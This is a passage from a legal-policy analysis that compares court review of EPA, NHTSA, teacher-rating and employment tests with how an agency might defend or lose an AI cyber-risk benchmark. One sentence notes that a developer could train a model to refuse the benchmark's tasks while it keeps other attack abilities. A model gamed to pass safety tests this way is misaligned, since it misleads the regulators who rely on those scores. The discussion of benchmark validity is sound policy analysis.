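| Substance | Limit on the leaching test (mg per litre) | Level in the real landfill liquid (mg per litre) |
|---|---|---|
| Arsenic | 5.0 | 6.55 |
| Fluoride | 48 | 2,228 |

The fluoride level was 46 times the limit. The test imitates an acidic dump, but this landfill was extremely alkaline, and arsenic and fluoride dissolve best in alkaline conditions. Reynolds had added sand to keep the kiln from clogging and limestone to make the fluoride less soluble, but these additives made the landfill more alkaline. The treatment satisfied the test while worsening a condition the test did not cover. Similarly, an AI developer could train a model to refuse the tasks in a benchmark but leave it able to carry out other kinds of attacks.

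EPA conceded in 1997 that the test was "not a good model" for this waste but kept using it to decide who complied. When small aluminium producers sued, EPA objected that the landfill data had arrived after it set the limits in April 1996. The court considered the data anyway, because EPA had reopened the question by reconsidering the limits in light of the data. EPA also argued that the treatment did some good because it destroyed most of the cyanide, but the court said this did not justify the test. The court repeated the rule that an agency acts arbitrarily if its model "bears no rational relationship to the reality it purports to represent", and added that an agency must give a full analytical defence of a model when someone challenges it.

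The smelters proved that the test was too lenient to protect the public, and the court cancelled the treatment standard. It also cancelled the ban on burying untreated linings, because Congress had meant the two to work together. This removed the smelters' duty to treat the linings before burying them, though the court offered to delay its order while EPA wrote temporary limits.

EPA had meanwhile looked for the evidence it lacked in 1993. Its *Applicability of the Toxicity Characteristic Leaching Procedure to Mineral Processing Waste* described past incidents in which mineral waste had, or might have, ended up with municipal waste. EPA rated only two of the 14 cases as "likely": one in which a witness had seen smelter waste going into a municipal landfill, and another in which unidentified slag had turned up at a landfill on an old strip mine. EPA could also show that many plants stood near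 towns and produced little enough waste for a municipal landfill to take.

In *Association of Battery Recyclers, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), the D.C. Circuit found this evidence sufficient for mineral wastes in general. The industry pointed out that nobody knew whether the waste in the eyewitness case was of a kind the rule covered. The court agreed that the evidence was inconclusive, but it required only that the landfill scenario be plausible, and it thought the evidence showed that.

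EPA lost on one waste, the residue from plants that once made gas for towns. The industry had stopped producing this waste about 40 years earlier, so new loads would reach a landfill only when somebody cleaned up an old site. EPA relied on a utilities' handbook that listed municipal landfills as an option for non-hazardous waste. The court said the handbook showed only that such disposal was possible, and cancelled use of the test for gas-plant waste. EPA (2002) later wrote that exclusion into its regulations.

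Judge Randolph, who had written the *Columbia Falls* opinion, dissented. EPA was applying the test to 358 types of mineral waste, and he could not see why his colleagues had singled out gas-plant waste. EPA had listed 14 examples of it lying with municipal waste, as many as for all the others together. The majority answered that nobody had challenged any other waste individually, and that dumping by working gas plants decades ago was little evidence of what clean-up crews would do now. Randolph's objection about the quantity of evidence is fair. But under the majority's approach, a company that can name a specific way its product differs from the rest can make the agency defend the test for that product.

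### A gas model for a solid chemical

The D.C. Circuit's *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1994) is the closest of these cases to an AI designation, because EPA used a fixed calculation to put a named product, the polyurethane foam ingredient MDI, in a high-risk category. A factory that cut its hazardous emissions by 90% could postpone stricter controls for six years, and could offset a small cut in one pollutant with a larger cut in another. But if the first pollutant was "high risk", the extra cuts in the second counted for only a tenth of their amount.

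EPA worked out how concentrated an imaginary gas would be near a typical factory that released ten tons of it a year, at 20°C, from a single ten-metre chimney. The answer was 5.02 micrograms per cubic metre, and EPA used it for all 189 pollutants on its list. It then compared this figure with the concentration a person could breathe for 70 years without harm, and designated a pollutant as high risk if the ratio was at least ten. For MDI the safe concentration was 0.05 micrograms, so the ratio was

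5.02 / 0.05 ≈ 100

and MDI was far over the line. EPA had originally planned a "reality check" that would have spared any pollutant unless at least one reporting factory emitted more than ten tons a year. It dropped the check because small factories did not report their emissions, and then dismissed as irrelevant the manufacturers' data showing that no factory emitted that much MDI.

The court accepted that every model simplifies and that EPA did not have to justify this one separately for each chemical. But MDI is a solid at both 20°C and 37°C, and it usually spreads as fine particles that settle quickly. EPA answered that factories probably released MDI at higher temperatures, but it had no evidence of this, and said that it "still believes" the model was appropriate. The court found no rational relationship between "the model and the molecule" and cancelled the designation. It also did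 so because the only harm EPA had linked to MDI was nasal damage in rats, which was not among the serious effects EPA had said it was looking for. EPA could begin again if it found another basis.

Two points in the opinion would matter to an AI developer. First, the court said it would look harder at an agency's answer to specific evidence of a poor fit if the agency meant to apply its model inflexibly. Second, it wanted that evidence to be specific. The manufacturers also objected that MDI leaks from many places in a factory instead of one chimney, but they lost because they had not shown that MDI was unusual in that respect. The court remarked that few rules fail arbitrary-and-capricious review, so the cases EPA lost do not show how often such challenges succeed.

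### Crash dummies and truck brakes

Unlike chemical companies, car and truck manufacturers could challenge a test for giving inconsistent results as well as for measuring the wrong thing, because the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 required safety standards to be practicable and "stated in objective terms".

The Sixth Circuit's *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972) concerned an earlier attempt at the passive-restraint requirement that led to *State Farm*. NHTSA wanted all new cars from August 1975 to have passive restraints that would protect people in a 30 mph crash. It would judge compliance by the forces on a test dummy. The dummy's specification, which came from the Society of Automotive Engineers, allowed the neck to be anything from stiff to floppy, which changed the forces on the head. It was also imprecise about the head and chest. Two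 dummies could both meet the specification and give different results for the same car. The Society's own subcommittee had warned that the specification described a research tool and was only a guide.

NHTSA replied that this was the best specification available and that a better one would follow. It also promised not to fail a car that had passed its manufacturer's test if the dummies caused the difference. The court found this promise inadequate because NHTSA itself would decide what had caused the difference. It held that an objective test must give identical results when testers duplicate the conditions exactly, must use a rational procedure that gives a decisive result, and must depend on instrument readings instead of people's opinions. It struck out the dummy specification, told NHTSA to write one that would give comparable results in different laboratories, and postponed the passive-restraint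 requirement until a reasonable time afterwards.

The court chose not to decide how well the dummy predicted injuries to real people, so *Chrysler* addresses reliability in the testers' sense but leaves construct validity open. Judge Miller, dissenting in part, thought that "objective" applied to the safety standard itself, not to the dummy used to check compliance. He warned that the ruling would indefinitely delay a device that promised to save lives.

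*Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (9th Cir. 1978) concerned a standard that required heavy trucks to stop from 60 mph within a set distance, which NHTSA had relaxed in stages from 217 feet to 293. NHTSA would test the trucks on surfaces with a "skid number" of 75, representing a dry road, or 30, representing a wet one. The formula behind these numbers contained a mathematical error and assumed a tyre that nobody made any more. The skid number of a real track also changes with time and use.

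The court applied the definition from *Chrysler* and decided that the test was objective, because a truck would get the same result if testers managed to recreate the surface. But the test was not practicable, because a manufacturer could not be sure that its track matched NHTSA's and would have to build better brakes than the standard required to be sure of passing. NHTSA said it allowed for this by testing on a stickier surface, with a skid number of 85. The court held that informal assurances were not enough and that manufacturers were entitled to formal criteria.

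*Paccar* also concerns products that pass a test and then fail in use. To meet the stopping distances, manufacturers had to fit stronger front brakes and early antilock devices. One freight company found the devices malfunctioning on 65% of the trailers it checked, and General Motors found 59% out of action in its own check. When the devices failed, the stronger brakes could make a truck jackknife. More than a year after the standard took effect, NHTSA admitted that it had done no compliance testing. The court called this an abuse of discretion and cancelled the 60 mph stopping distances until NHTSA had better evidence that trucks with the new systems were safe on the road.

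### When an agency gives up on an inconsistent test

An agency may respond to criticism of a test by abandoning it, as NHTSA tried to do with its test for grading tyres. Congress had ordered a grading system in 1966 to help people choose tyres, but the agency did not put it into effect until 1979. To grade treadwear, manufacturers drove tyres for 6,400 miles around a course at San Angelo, Texas, and measured the tread every 800 miles. The cars travelled in convoy, and one carried reference tyres so that testers could correct for changes in the road and weather.

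Tyre makers had argued all along that the results would mislead the public. In 1976 the Sixth Circuit rejected most of their challenge in *Goodrich Company v. Department of Transportation*, saying that the law called for "reasonably fair and reasonably reliable grading procedures, not theoretical perfection". The court was using "reliable" in the courts' broad sense. But in 1983 NHTSA adopted the tyre makers' view and suspended treadwear grading indefinitely. It blamed inconsistent scales, tread gauges, wheel alignment, drivers and weather, as well as differences in how manufacturers turned their results into grades.

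Two consumer groups sued. In *Public Citizen v. Steed* (1984), NHTSA asked the D.C. Circuit for more lenient review, arguing that its suspension of treadwear grades was temporary. The court treated an indefinite suspension as a revocation, applied *State Farm* in full and found the decision arbitrary. NHTSA had called treadwear the most meaningful grade for consumers. In 1981 it had proposed a standard way of assigning grades, but it took no further action on the proposal. The agency had dropped the grades while it studied the faults instead of trying to correct them.

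The court cancelled the suspension, and NHTSA brought the treadwear grades back in December 1984, but they remained imperfect. In a letter to a lawyer, NHTSA warned that nobody could convert a grade into mileage without assuming the same roads, speeds, vehicles and careful maintenance as in the test. A decade later, it was consulting the public about inflated grades.

*Steed* would help an agency's critics only where Congress had ordered the agency to run a test. If a statute required a federal agency to grade AI models for cyber risk and scores varied from run to run, the agency would have to consider obvious fixes, such as averaging several runs, before it could stop grading. An agency that had created a benchmark on its own initiative would have more freedom to drop it but would still have to give reasons.

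### A cyber benchmark that misses real networks

The courts in these cases tolerated considerable imprecision. They let agencies assume a worst case that seldom happened, leave out an effect nobody could yet quantify, and use a road test whose results varied. They ruled against an agency when it kept using a test that it knew, or had been shown, was wrong for the product in question and could not explain why. Where the statute required objective terms, they also rejected a test whose results two careful laboratories could not reproduce.

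Suppose each of the 100 tasks in Model A's benchmark presents one faulty program on an isolated machine. An intruder in a real network also has to find the faulty program, move from machine to machine and avoid the staff who watch for break-ins. The score of 53 could therefore exaggerate the danger. The developer might try to prove this by testing Model A on a practice network with active defenders, where it fails in all 20 attempts.

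Under the reasoning in *Edison Electric* and *Battery Recyclers*, the agency would need some evidence that a model with these skills could plausibly do harm, such as records of hospitals with unwatched networks or a couple of documented intrusions. It would not have to show that most networks resemble its benchmark. Its position would be stronger if its statute covered models that "may" be dangerous, because the courts relied on that word in both the waste law and the air-pollution law. If the agency answered only that it still believed in its benchmark, it would be in the same position as EPA was over MDI.

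Test evidence is also less decisive for a model than for a molecule, because a model's results can vary between attempts. MDI is a solid at 20°C every time a chemist checks. A model with a 14% chance of breaking in on each independent attempt would still fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05), yet an attacker who used it ten times would have a 78% chance of getting in at least once. The agency could fairly say that 20 failures did not rule out a serious danger.

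The benchmark might instead understate the danger. Suppose a second model scores 41 and escapes designation, and the agency then learns that criminals have used it to break into several companies by tricking employees into revealing their passwords. None of the 100 tasks involves this kind of deception. If the agency admitted that its benchmark missed this and kept clearing similar models because they scored low, *Columbia Falls* would be a strong precedent against it. The agency could defend itself by explaining, as EPA did over chloroform, why it could not yet measure the missing ability. It would be safer still to let officials designate a model on evidence of actual attacks, whatever its score. Because the benchmark would then be less rigid, a court applying *Chemical Manufacturers* would have less reason to examine it closely.

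The comparison with waste fails because AI models change quickly. EPA took about five years to gather its evidence on mineral waste and defend the test in a new rule, and the waste's chemistry changed little in that time. A developer can update a model within weeks, and a finding about one version may not hold for the next, as the UK AI Security Institute's results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra showed. If a court sent a benchmark back for five years of further study, the models studied would be out of use by the end. An agency could reasonably argue that this justifies more latitude, but a developer could argue from the same facts that an old comparison with real networks no longer supports a new designation.

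Elicitation causes a deeper problem. EPA could compare its laboratory result with the liquid in an actual landfill, but there is no single real-world result to compare with an AI model's score, because what the model does in a network depends on who is using it, with what tools and for how long. The developer and the agency might both run honest trials in realistic networks and get very different results. A court would then have to decide which set-up was closer to a likely attacker's, and it would probably defer to the agency.

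If Congress required AI tests to be objective, as it did for vehicle safety, elicitation would raise another problem. A benchmark that let testers choose the tools and the number of attempts would be as loosely specified as the dummy's neck in *Chrysler*. Even a fully specified test might not produce identical results on every run, so a judge who took the *Chrysler* definition literally would reject almost any test of a language model. It would be more sensible to read the definition as allowing a rule based on the average of many runs, with a stated tolerance.

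NHTSA noted at the time that it could legally fix every detail of a dummy with blueprints. An AI agency could do the same with its testing set-up, down to the exact instructions and software. But human bodies do not change from year to year, while people keep finding better ways to get results from a model. Scores from a fixed set-up would be repeatable but would fall increasingly below what attackers could achieve. The agency would have to revise the set-up often, and *Chrysler* gives some support for that. NHTSA had issued 24 notices about its standard in just over three years, and the manufacturers complained that the requirements kept changing. The court saw nothing unlawful in that, partly because the manufacturers had asked for most of the changes.

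## Court decisions on scores that rate teachers, pupils and job applicants

Chemists can check a leaching test's prediction by taking measurements in a real landfill, but nobody can measure good teaching, literacy or aptitude for police work so directly. Testers have to infer these qualities from people's answers, just as they infer a model's hacking ability from the tasks it solves. Court cases about such scores therefore come closest to a dispute over construct validity, because testing experts argued before judges about whether a score measured the quality it was named after. The experts often made similar criticisms, but the outcomes depended heavily on which legal right the challenger relied on and who had the burden of proof.

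### A teacher's fall from 14 to 1

New York State gave Sheri Lederman, a fourth-grade teacher on Long Island, a growth score of 14 out of 20 ("effective") for 2012–13 and 1 out of 20 ("ineffective") for 2013–14, though her two classes had done about equally well. In 2012–13, 68.75% of her pupils met the state's standards in English, and the same percentage met them in mathematics. In 2013–14, 61.1% met them in English and 72.2% in mathematics, about twice the state average of 31%.

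The state replied that its model measured growth rather than attainment. The model predicted each pupil's result from the results of similar pupils across the state and rated the teacher on the difference. It also put teachers into four categories of fixed size, so 7% would be rated ineffective every year. Pupils already at the top of the scale had little room to improve, but their scores could drop a long way. One of Lederman's pupils had reached the top percentile in third-grade mathematics with 394 points, and the model predicted 399 for the following year. The pupil got 64 questions right and two wrong, which came to 377 points, and Lederman received a growth score of 27 out of 100 for that pupil.

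In *Lederman v. King* (2016), Justice Roger McDonough, a state trial judge, found Lederman's score arbitrary and capricious. He accepted her experts' evidence that the model was biased against teachers with unusually strong or weak pupils, and that strong pupils could not show as much growth as weaker ones. He also noted that her classes were small and had many strong pupils, and that the state had not explained why her score fell from 14 to 1. He found it most telling that the fixed categories would rate the same share of teachers ineffective even if every pupil in the state improved.

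The state's evidence against bias was stronger than the ruling suggests. Its economist picked the 100 teachers whose pupils had the most similar earlier results. The model had rated three of them ineffective and 12 developing, the next category up. Statewide, the figures were 7% and 9%. A strong bias against such teachers should have produced more low ratings. McDonough thought the analysis lacked the detail he needed to assess it. It also did not explain why one teacher's score had changed so much. Two experts knew of no published research claiming that a single year of results gives a reliable score.

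McDonough cancelled only Lederman's score of 1. He treated the challenge to the growth model itself as moot because New York had already suspended its use in teachers' annual reviews for four years and promised a new model. Lederman had the burden of proof throughout, and a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts.

An AI developer could still use the reasoning if two versions of a model did equally well on other tests but scored 20 and then 53 on the agency's benchmark, and the agency could not explain the difference. The objection to fixed categories also applies to any designation that depends on a model's rank. According to the leaked description of the White House framework, a covered model has "state-of-the-art" capabilities. Some model always leads the field, whether or not it is dangerous, so the framework would have to rely on its separate requirement of a national security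 risk to single out dangerous models.

### Houston's secret formula

Houston's school district bought its teacher scores from SAS, a software company that kept the formula secret even from the district. For each teacher, SAS compared the growth in pupils' test results with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error to get an index. Teachers whose index fell below −2 got the lowest rating. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 23 of every 1,000 exactly average teachers would get that rating by chance. In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

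The teachers' union and nine teachers sued under the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars states from taking property without due process of law. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas distinguished whether SAS had applied its own formula correctly to the right data from whether a correctly calculated score measured effective teaching.

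On the first question, the judge allowed the teachers to go to trial. Most of them had contracts that gave them a property interest in their jobs. The district did not check the scores, and teachers could not reproduce them. Even their expert, who had much more access to the computer code, had failed to do so. The district also would not promptly correct a mistake, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which might change other people's scores. An appeals court had once overturned the dismissal of two air traffic controllers because the only evidence of drug use was urine samples that had been destroyed and could not be retested. Applying the same principle, the judge held that SAS could keep its trade secrets but the district could not use them to dismiss people.

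The teachers lost on the second question. They argued that the scores were unstable, biased against teachers of certain classes and inconsistent with other measures of good teaching. The judge took these criticisms "at face value" but still ruled for the district, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" and required only a rational connection between the scores and the district's goal. One of the teachers' experts had conceded that the scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results.

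The judge also drew on a Tennessee case in which the court reasoned that a 68% confidence level must be rational because a civil trial requires only 51%. That comparison is mistaken because a confidence level describes how often a method's intervals would contain the true value over many uses, not the probability that a particular teacher is below average.

Professors Jesse Rothstein and Audrey Amrein-Beardsley gave evidence against the scores in New York and Houston. Their criticisms helped to cancel a score in New York, but the challenge to the scores' validity failed in Houston. The New York judge asked whether the state had a sound basis for one teacher's rating, while the Texas judge asked whether any rational official could have adopted the whole system.

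The district settled before trial in October 2017. It agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" scores as a basis for dismissal, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. The American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement* explains that the ban applies as long as a teacher cannot independently test or challenge the score. The settlement would therefore allow scores from a published formula that anyone could check, even if the formula measured teaching badly.

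### Florida's school-leaving test

In 1978 Florida made passing a functional literacy test a condition of receiving a high school diploma. By May 1979 about 20% of black seniors had not passed, compared with 1.9% of white seniors. In *Debra P. v. Turlington* (Fay, 1981), a federal appeals court accepted the test's construct validity, meaning that it measured functional literacy as the state defined it, the ability to apply reading, writing and arithmetic to everyday problems.

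Although the test measured the skills it was named for, the court refused to let Florida withhold diplomas because the state lacked evidence to justify using the results that way. Florida had conceded that it made no effort to find out whether its schools taught the tested skills. Pupils had to attend school and could expect a diploma if they passed their courses, so the court treated the diploma as a property interest. Withholding it because of a test on untaught material would be fundamentally unfair, and the state had to prove that the test covered what its schools taught.

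Florida then commissioned the missing evidence. Consultants surveyed all 65,000 teachers in the state, of whom 47,000 replied. They also surveyed every school district, sent teams to check the districts' answers, and asked 3,200 pupils what they had learned. Between 90% and 99% of the pupils said that their schools had taught them the skills. In *Debra P. v. Turlington* (1983), the trial judge, Carr, reduced the issue to whether Florida was "teaching what it is testing", and found that it was.

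The study covered only the school year 1981–82, although the first pupils at risk had started school in the early 1970s. One of the pupils' experts found that failures were most common in the districts where teachers reported teaching the fewest tested skills. In *Debra P. v. Turlington*, Anderson (1984) upheld the trial judge's finding but admitted some concern about the earlier years. The appeals court relied on the pupil survey, on Florida's extra teaching for those who failed, and on the trial judge's freedom to choose between experts. The experts had conceded that their profession had no accepted standard for deciding whether schools had taught what a test covered.

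Placing the burden of proof on the state led to a large study that probably would not have existed otherwise, but the study did not have to be very good. A Georgia case shows more clearly how much the burden matters. In *Anderson v. Banks* (Edenfield, 1982), the judge had heard the evidence about a school district's exit test and was inclined to uphold it as rational. After the 1981 Florida ruling came out, he applied it to the same evidence and ruled against the district because it had not shown that the test was fair.

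### Employment tests and the duty to validate

US law formally requires employers to validate employment tests. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination at work, and in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) the Supreme Court applied it to tests that exclude more applicants of one race than another, even if the employer does not intend to discriminate. An employer can defend such a test by showing that it relates to job performance. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) that the question of whether a screening device measures what the job requires applies equally to software that scores job applications.

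In *Albemarle Paper Company v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court considered a North Carolina paper mill's use of general ability tests to choose workers for skilled jobs. Shortly before trial, the mill tried to justify the tests by having a psychologist compare current workers' scores with their supervisors' rankings of them. The Court found the study inadequate for several reasons. Scores matched the rankings in some groups of jobs but not in others. The supervisors had no clear standard for ranking people, so nobody could tell what they had been judging. The study concentrated on jobs near the top of the promotion ladder. The workers in it were also experienced and white, while many applicants were young, inexperienced and black.

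Studies of AI benchmarks could easily repeat these faults. An agency might ask specialists to rank models by how dangerous they seem, without defining danger, and then report that the ranking agrees with the benchmark. Or it might validate the benchmark on last year's models and then apply it to a new model that uses different tools.

Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. The Guidelines treat a test that disproportionately excludes a race, sex or ethnic group as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. An employer whose test has no such effect need not validate it under this rule, even if the test is poor. Employers can validate a test with evidence that its scores predict job performance, that its content represents the job, or that it measures a trait the job requires. The Guidelines do not accept a test's general reputation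 as evidence of validity, although general acceptance counts in a test's favour under *Daubert*.

The Second Circuit worked out what content evidence requires in *Guardians Association v. Civil Service Commission* (1980), a case about New York City's entrance exam for police officers. It set five conditions:

- The testers made a suitable analysis of the job.
- They used reasonable competence in constructing the test.
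- The content of the test relates to the content of the job.
- The content also represents the job.
- The scoring usefully identifies the applicants who can do the job better.

The city's main difficulty was its scoring, because it had ranked candidates by their exact marks, although thousands were within a few points of each other, and had set the pass mark to produce roughly as many recruits as it needed. The court wanted an independent basis for the pass mark, such as an expert estimate of the ability the job requires or a natural break in the distribution of scores. By that standard, a threshold of 50 for AI models would be defensible if most models scored below 30 and a few scored above 55, but much harder to defend if dozens scored between 45 and 55. The standard is stricter than the one in the *State Farm* cases on numerical lines, where judges usually accept any figure reasonably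 related to the problem.

### The Guidelines in 2026

The Guidelines may not last much longer. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), that the rules on validation studies are unlawful because they push employers towards decisions based on race. In its view, courts should presume that aptitude tests are job-related, and an employer need only show that a test rationally serves a valid business purpose. That is close to the standard under which Houston's teachers lost their validity claim.

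The government's personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective 31 July, though federal agencies must still use job-related procedures, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC has sent its proposal to rescind the Guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

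Rescission would not end the duty, because Congress wrote part of it into Title VII in 1991. Once a plaintiff proves that a test disproportionately excludes a protected group, the employer must "demonstrate" that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the Justice Department's opinion binds only the EEOC, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims remain available. An employer that stopped validating its tests could still lose a lawsuit by a rejected applicant. But judges would have to decide how much evidence "demonstrate" requires without the detailed rules that helped them for nearly 50 years.

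### Which legal grounds are open to an AI developer

Title VII produced the strictest demands, but a developer contesting a designation can't rely on it because it covers discrimination by employers, and an agency testing Model A isn't acting as one. Congress could copy the wording of the 1991 amendment into an AI law and require an agency to demonstrate that its benchmark is related to the danger it is meant to measure. That would shift to the agency the burden of proof that a challenger normally bears under *State Farm*.

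The constitutional right to due process is more promising, because it also protects companies and the Fifth Amendment applies it to the federal government. But the teachers and pupils each stood to lose something the law recognised as property. A label that imposes no duties may not take anything from a developer that due process protects, since the Supreme Court held in *Paul v. Davis* (1976) that damage to reputation alone does not trigger the right. Model A's designation is different because it delays the release of the developer's own product by a month.

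If a court accepted that as a loss of property, the Houston ruling would support a demand for whatever the developer needed to check the score, such as the test transcripts and the program that marked them, but not for evidence that the tasks resemble real attacks. The ruling concerned a company's trade secrets, whereas a government that had classified its benchmark would also object on national security grounds. Due process would not help much in challenging the threshold itself either, because a general rule does not usually entitle each affected company to a hearing.

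The Florida ruling would help AI developers more, since it made the state prove that its test was fair, but a court is unlikely to extend it to them. The ruling depended on compulsory schooling and the expectation of a diploma, and the court was also concerned about the lasting effects of segregated schools. A developer's complaint would also usually be the opposite of the pupils' complaint. Florida's pupils might have failed because nobody had taught them the material, whereas Model A might have passed because its training data contained the answers.

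That leaves ordinary review of whether a decision was reasonable, the ground on which Lederman won. A developer can seek this review against a federal agency under the APA, or against New York's Department of Financial Services under state law, without proving discrimination or a loss of property. The developer has to bring its own experts, as Lederman did, and the agency can win by answering them adequately. A developer could also submit the *Guardians* conditions as a comment when the agency proposes its benchmark. The agency would not have to meet them, but it would have to explain why it rejected any that mattered to the result.

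### Standards written for people

An agency could answer that comment by objecting that professional testing standards were never meant for software. In *Debra P.*, the appeals court took its definitions of validity from the American Psychological Association's standards, which are about human test-takers. Psychologists can compare hundreds of applicants' test scores with their job records, but there are few frontier models and many of them are closely related. With 12 models, even if they were independent, a correlation between benchmark scores and success on a practice network would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Human abilities also tend to be correlated. A person who solves difficult hacking puzzles can probably read a network diagram, while a model may do one and fail at the other. Much of the law on testing also exists to protect people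 from unfair treatment, a protection that models do not need.

The last point is why Title VII does not apply, but an agency must still explain its conclusion. EPA had to defend its leaching test for landfill waste even though fairness to the thing tested was not at issue. AI models have uneven abilities, so an agency cannot assume that success at one task implies success at another, as an employer often can with a person. This is a reason to ask for more evidence of validity.

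The small number of models is an obstacle to statistical studies, but an agency could still use the kind of content evidence that *Guardians* describes. It could study records of past intrusions, list the steps attackers took and check how many the 100 tasks cover. This would be cheaper than a trial on a defended network, and a court could follow it without knowing much statistics. Leaked answers would still be a bigger problem than in a police exam, where the city can keep the questions secret until exam day.

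## Information-quality rules and the question of scientific standards inside agencies

Congress made employers answerable in court for some of their tests, but for federal agencies it has passed only a short, general law on the quality of the information they publish. Lawyers who wanted more have tried to apply the courts' Daubert criteria to agencies. Neither the law nor the criteria give an AI developer much basis for a court challenge, but a developer can use the law to put a technical criticism on the record and usually get a written answer.

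### Whether Daubert binds agencies

Rule 702 and *Daubert* bind courts, not agencies. An agency writing a regulation gathers studies and comments and weighs them itself, so there is no jury to protect from unreliable expert testimony. The APA requires "reliable, probative, and substantial evidence" in formal hearings, but agencies write most regulations without such hearings.

Some courts have still applied what they call the spirit of *Daubert* to agency hearings. In *Niam v. Ashcroft*, Judge Posner (2004) considered the asylum claim of the Blagoevs, a family of Bulgarian anti-communists. The immigration judge had relied on a State Department profile which said that Bulgaria was now safe for people like them. Nobody could cross-examine its anonymous authors. The immigration judge had also excluded an affidavit from Juliet Johnson, a political scientist who taught Eastern European politics,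 after the government's lawyer pointed out that she published mostly on Russia, and he would not let her testify by telephone from Prague.

Posner wrote that *Daubert* did not strictly apply but that junk science has no more place in an agency than in a court. He then used that principle to let evidence in, reasoning that it would be odd for an agency to filter experts more strictly than a court does while giving great weight to anonymous reports. Model A's developer could make the same complaint if officials refused to hear its testing expert but relied on a benchmark whose designers they would not name. But the ruling concerned a hearing about particular people, and the same appeals court had refused in 1995 to apply *Daubert* to a Forest Service decision.

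### The "regulatory Daubert" proposal

Miller and Rein (2001), in *Daubert Executive Order*, complained that courts uphold agency science if the record contains "some support" for it, which they thought could not survive analysis under *Daubert*. Two years later Raul and Dwyer (2003), in *Regulatory Daubert*, set out how judges could do better. In every case involving agency science, a court would ask whether:

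- the agency's methods were reliable and scientifically valid;
- its evidence was relevant to the issue;
- it had disclosed its scientific assumptions and uncertainties;
- the evidence supported its conclusion;
- it had considered all the important factors;
- it had reasoned from the facts to its choice.

If so, the court would defer. Raul and Dwyer readily say that most of this repeats *State Farm*, since they want to show that the APA already permits it. Only the question about valid methods could change results. Under *State Farm*, Model A's agency could probably keep a benchmark that nobody had compared with real attacks, provided it explained why. But a judge who had to find the method scientifically valid might reject the benchmark whatever the agency's explanation.

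No court had adopted the idea when Raul and Dwyer wrote, and two had rejected it. In the Forest Service case, the court called such review "intrusive, undeferential, and not required", but conceded that it might improve how agencies document their science. Raul and Dwyer fairly respond that the parties in both cases had barely argued the point.

Their evidence that agencies need this treatment is weaker. They cite a 1992 expert panel, which reported that many people perceived EPA's science as "adjusted to fit policy", and years of criticism from congressional auditors. Wagner (2003), in *The "Bad Science" Fiction*, replies that nobody has shown that agencies regularly rely on methodologically unsound studies. She describes a regulatory decision as a zigzag between questions scientists can answer and questions they cannot. For example, they can find the dose that gives tumours to half of a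 group of mice, but they cannot establish how much cancer a society should tolerate, and without human tests they have no verified way to get from a high dose in mice to a low dose in people.

Setting a threshold with a cyber benchmark also alternates between policy and technical judgments. Officials choose how much risk to accept, testers count the tasks a model solves, and someone then has to guess how far success on isolated machines carries over to a defended network. That guess is partly a policy choice about whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate the risk. If a judge required scientific proof of it, that proof may not exist, and the agency would in practice be unable to set any threshold.

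Raul and Dwyer draw on an earlier article by Wagner, in which she accused agencies of presenting policy choices as science, so all three authors want agencies to separate science from policy openly. They disagree about whether tougher judges would make agencies do this. Wagner also worries about the supply of research, because a company that studies its product's dangers is as likely to bring regulation on itself as to avoid it, and excluding imperfect studies does not produce better ones.

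Law professor Thomas McGarity, who contributed to the same 2003 symposium, Law and Contemporary Problems' *Science in the Regulatory Process*, objected to how courts apply *Daubert*. He argued that judges tend to examine studies one at a time and reject each for its flaws until none remain, whereas scientists who assess risk weigh the studies together. Justice Stevens had made the same complaint in *Joiner*.

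Suppose officials start with a 20% belief that a model is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4. They then receive four independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely to turn up if the model is dangerous as if it is not. Any one of them raises the probability only to 33%, but together they multiply the odds by 2⁴ = 16, giving odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. A judge who struck out each piece as too weak by itself would leave the officials at 20%. However, the odds multiply this way only if the pieces are independent. Four cyber benchmarks whose answers all leaked into the same training data may provide little more evidence than one, and a court that looked closely at each would be more likely to notice this.

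An abstract posted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy adds that courts are not obviously better than agencies at judging science, and that Rule 702 screens out speculation about past events while regulators often have to speculate about future ones. Congress has authorised agencies in several statutes to regulate before the science is conclusive, as Mahon (2006) notes in *Regulatory Peer Review*. These objections are strong against requiring every step to pass a test of scientific validity, but much weaker against requiring an agency to list its assumptions, which would take the agency little work and which Wagner also favours.

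### The Information Quality Act

Congress had by then adopted a milder reform, the Information Quality Act, which became law in December 2000 as section 515 of a spending act (Copeland 2006, *The Information Quality Act*). It passed without hearings or public debate, and Wagner cites reports that an industry lobbyist, Jim Tozzi, was its main drafter. The Act requires the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that supervises agencies, to issue guidelines on the "quality, objectivity, utility, and integrity" of the information agencies give the public. Each agency must then write its own guidelines and let affected persons "seek and obtain" correction of information that does not comply.

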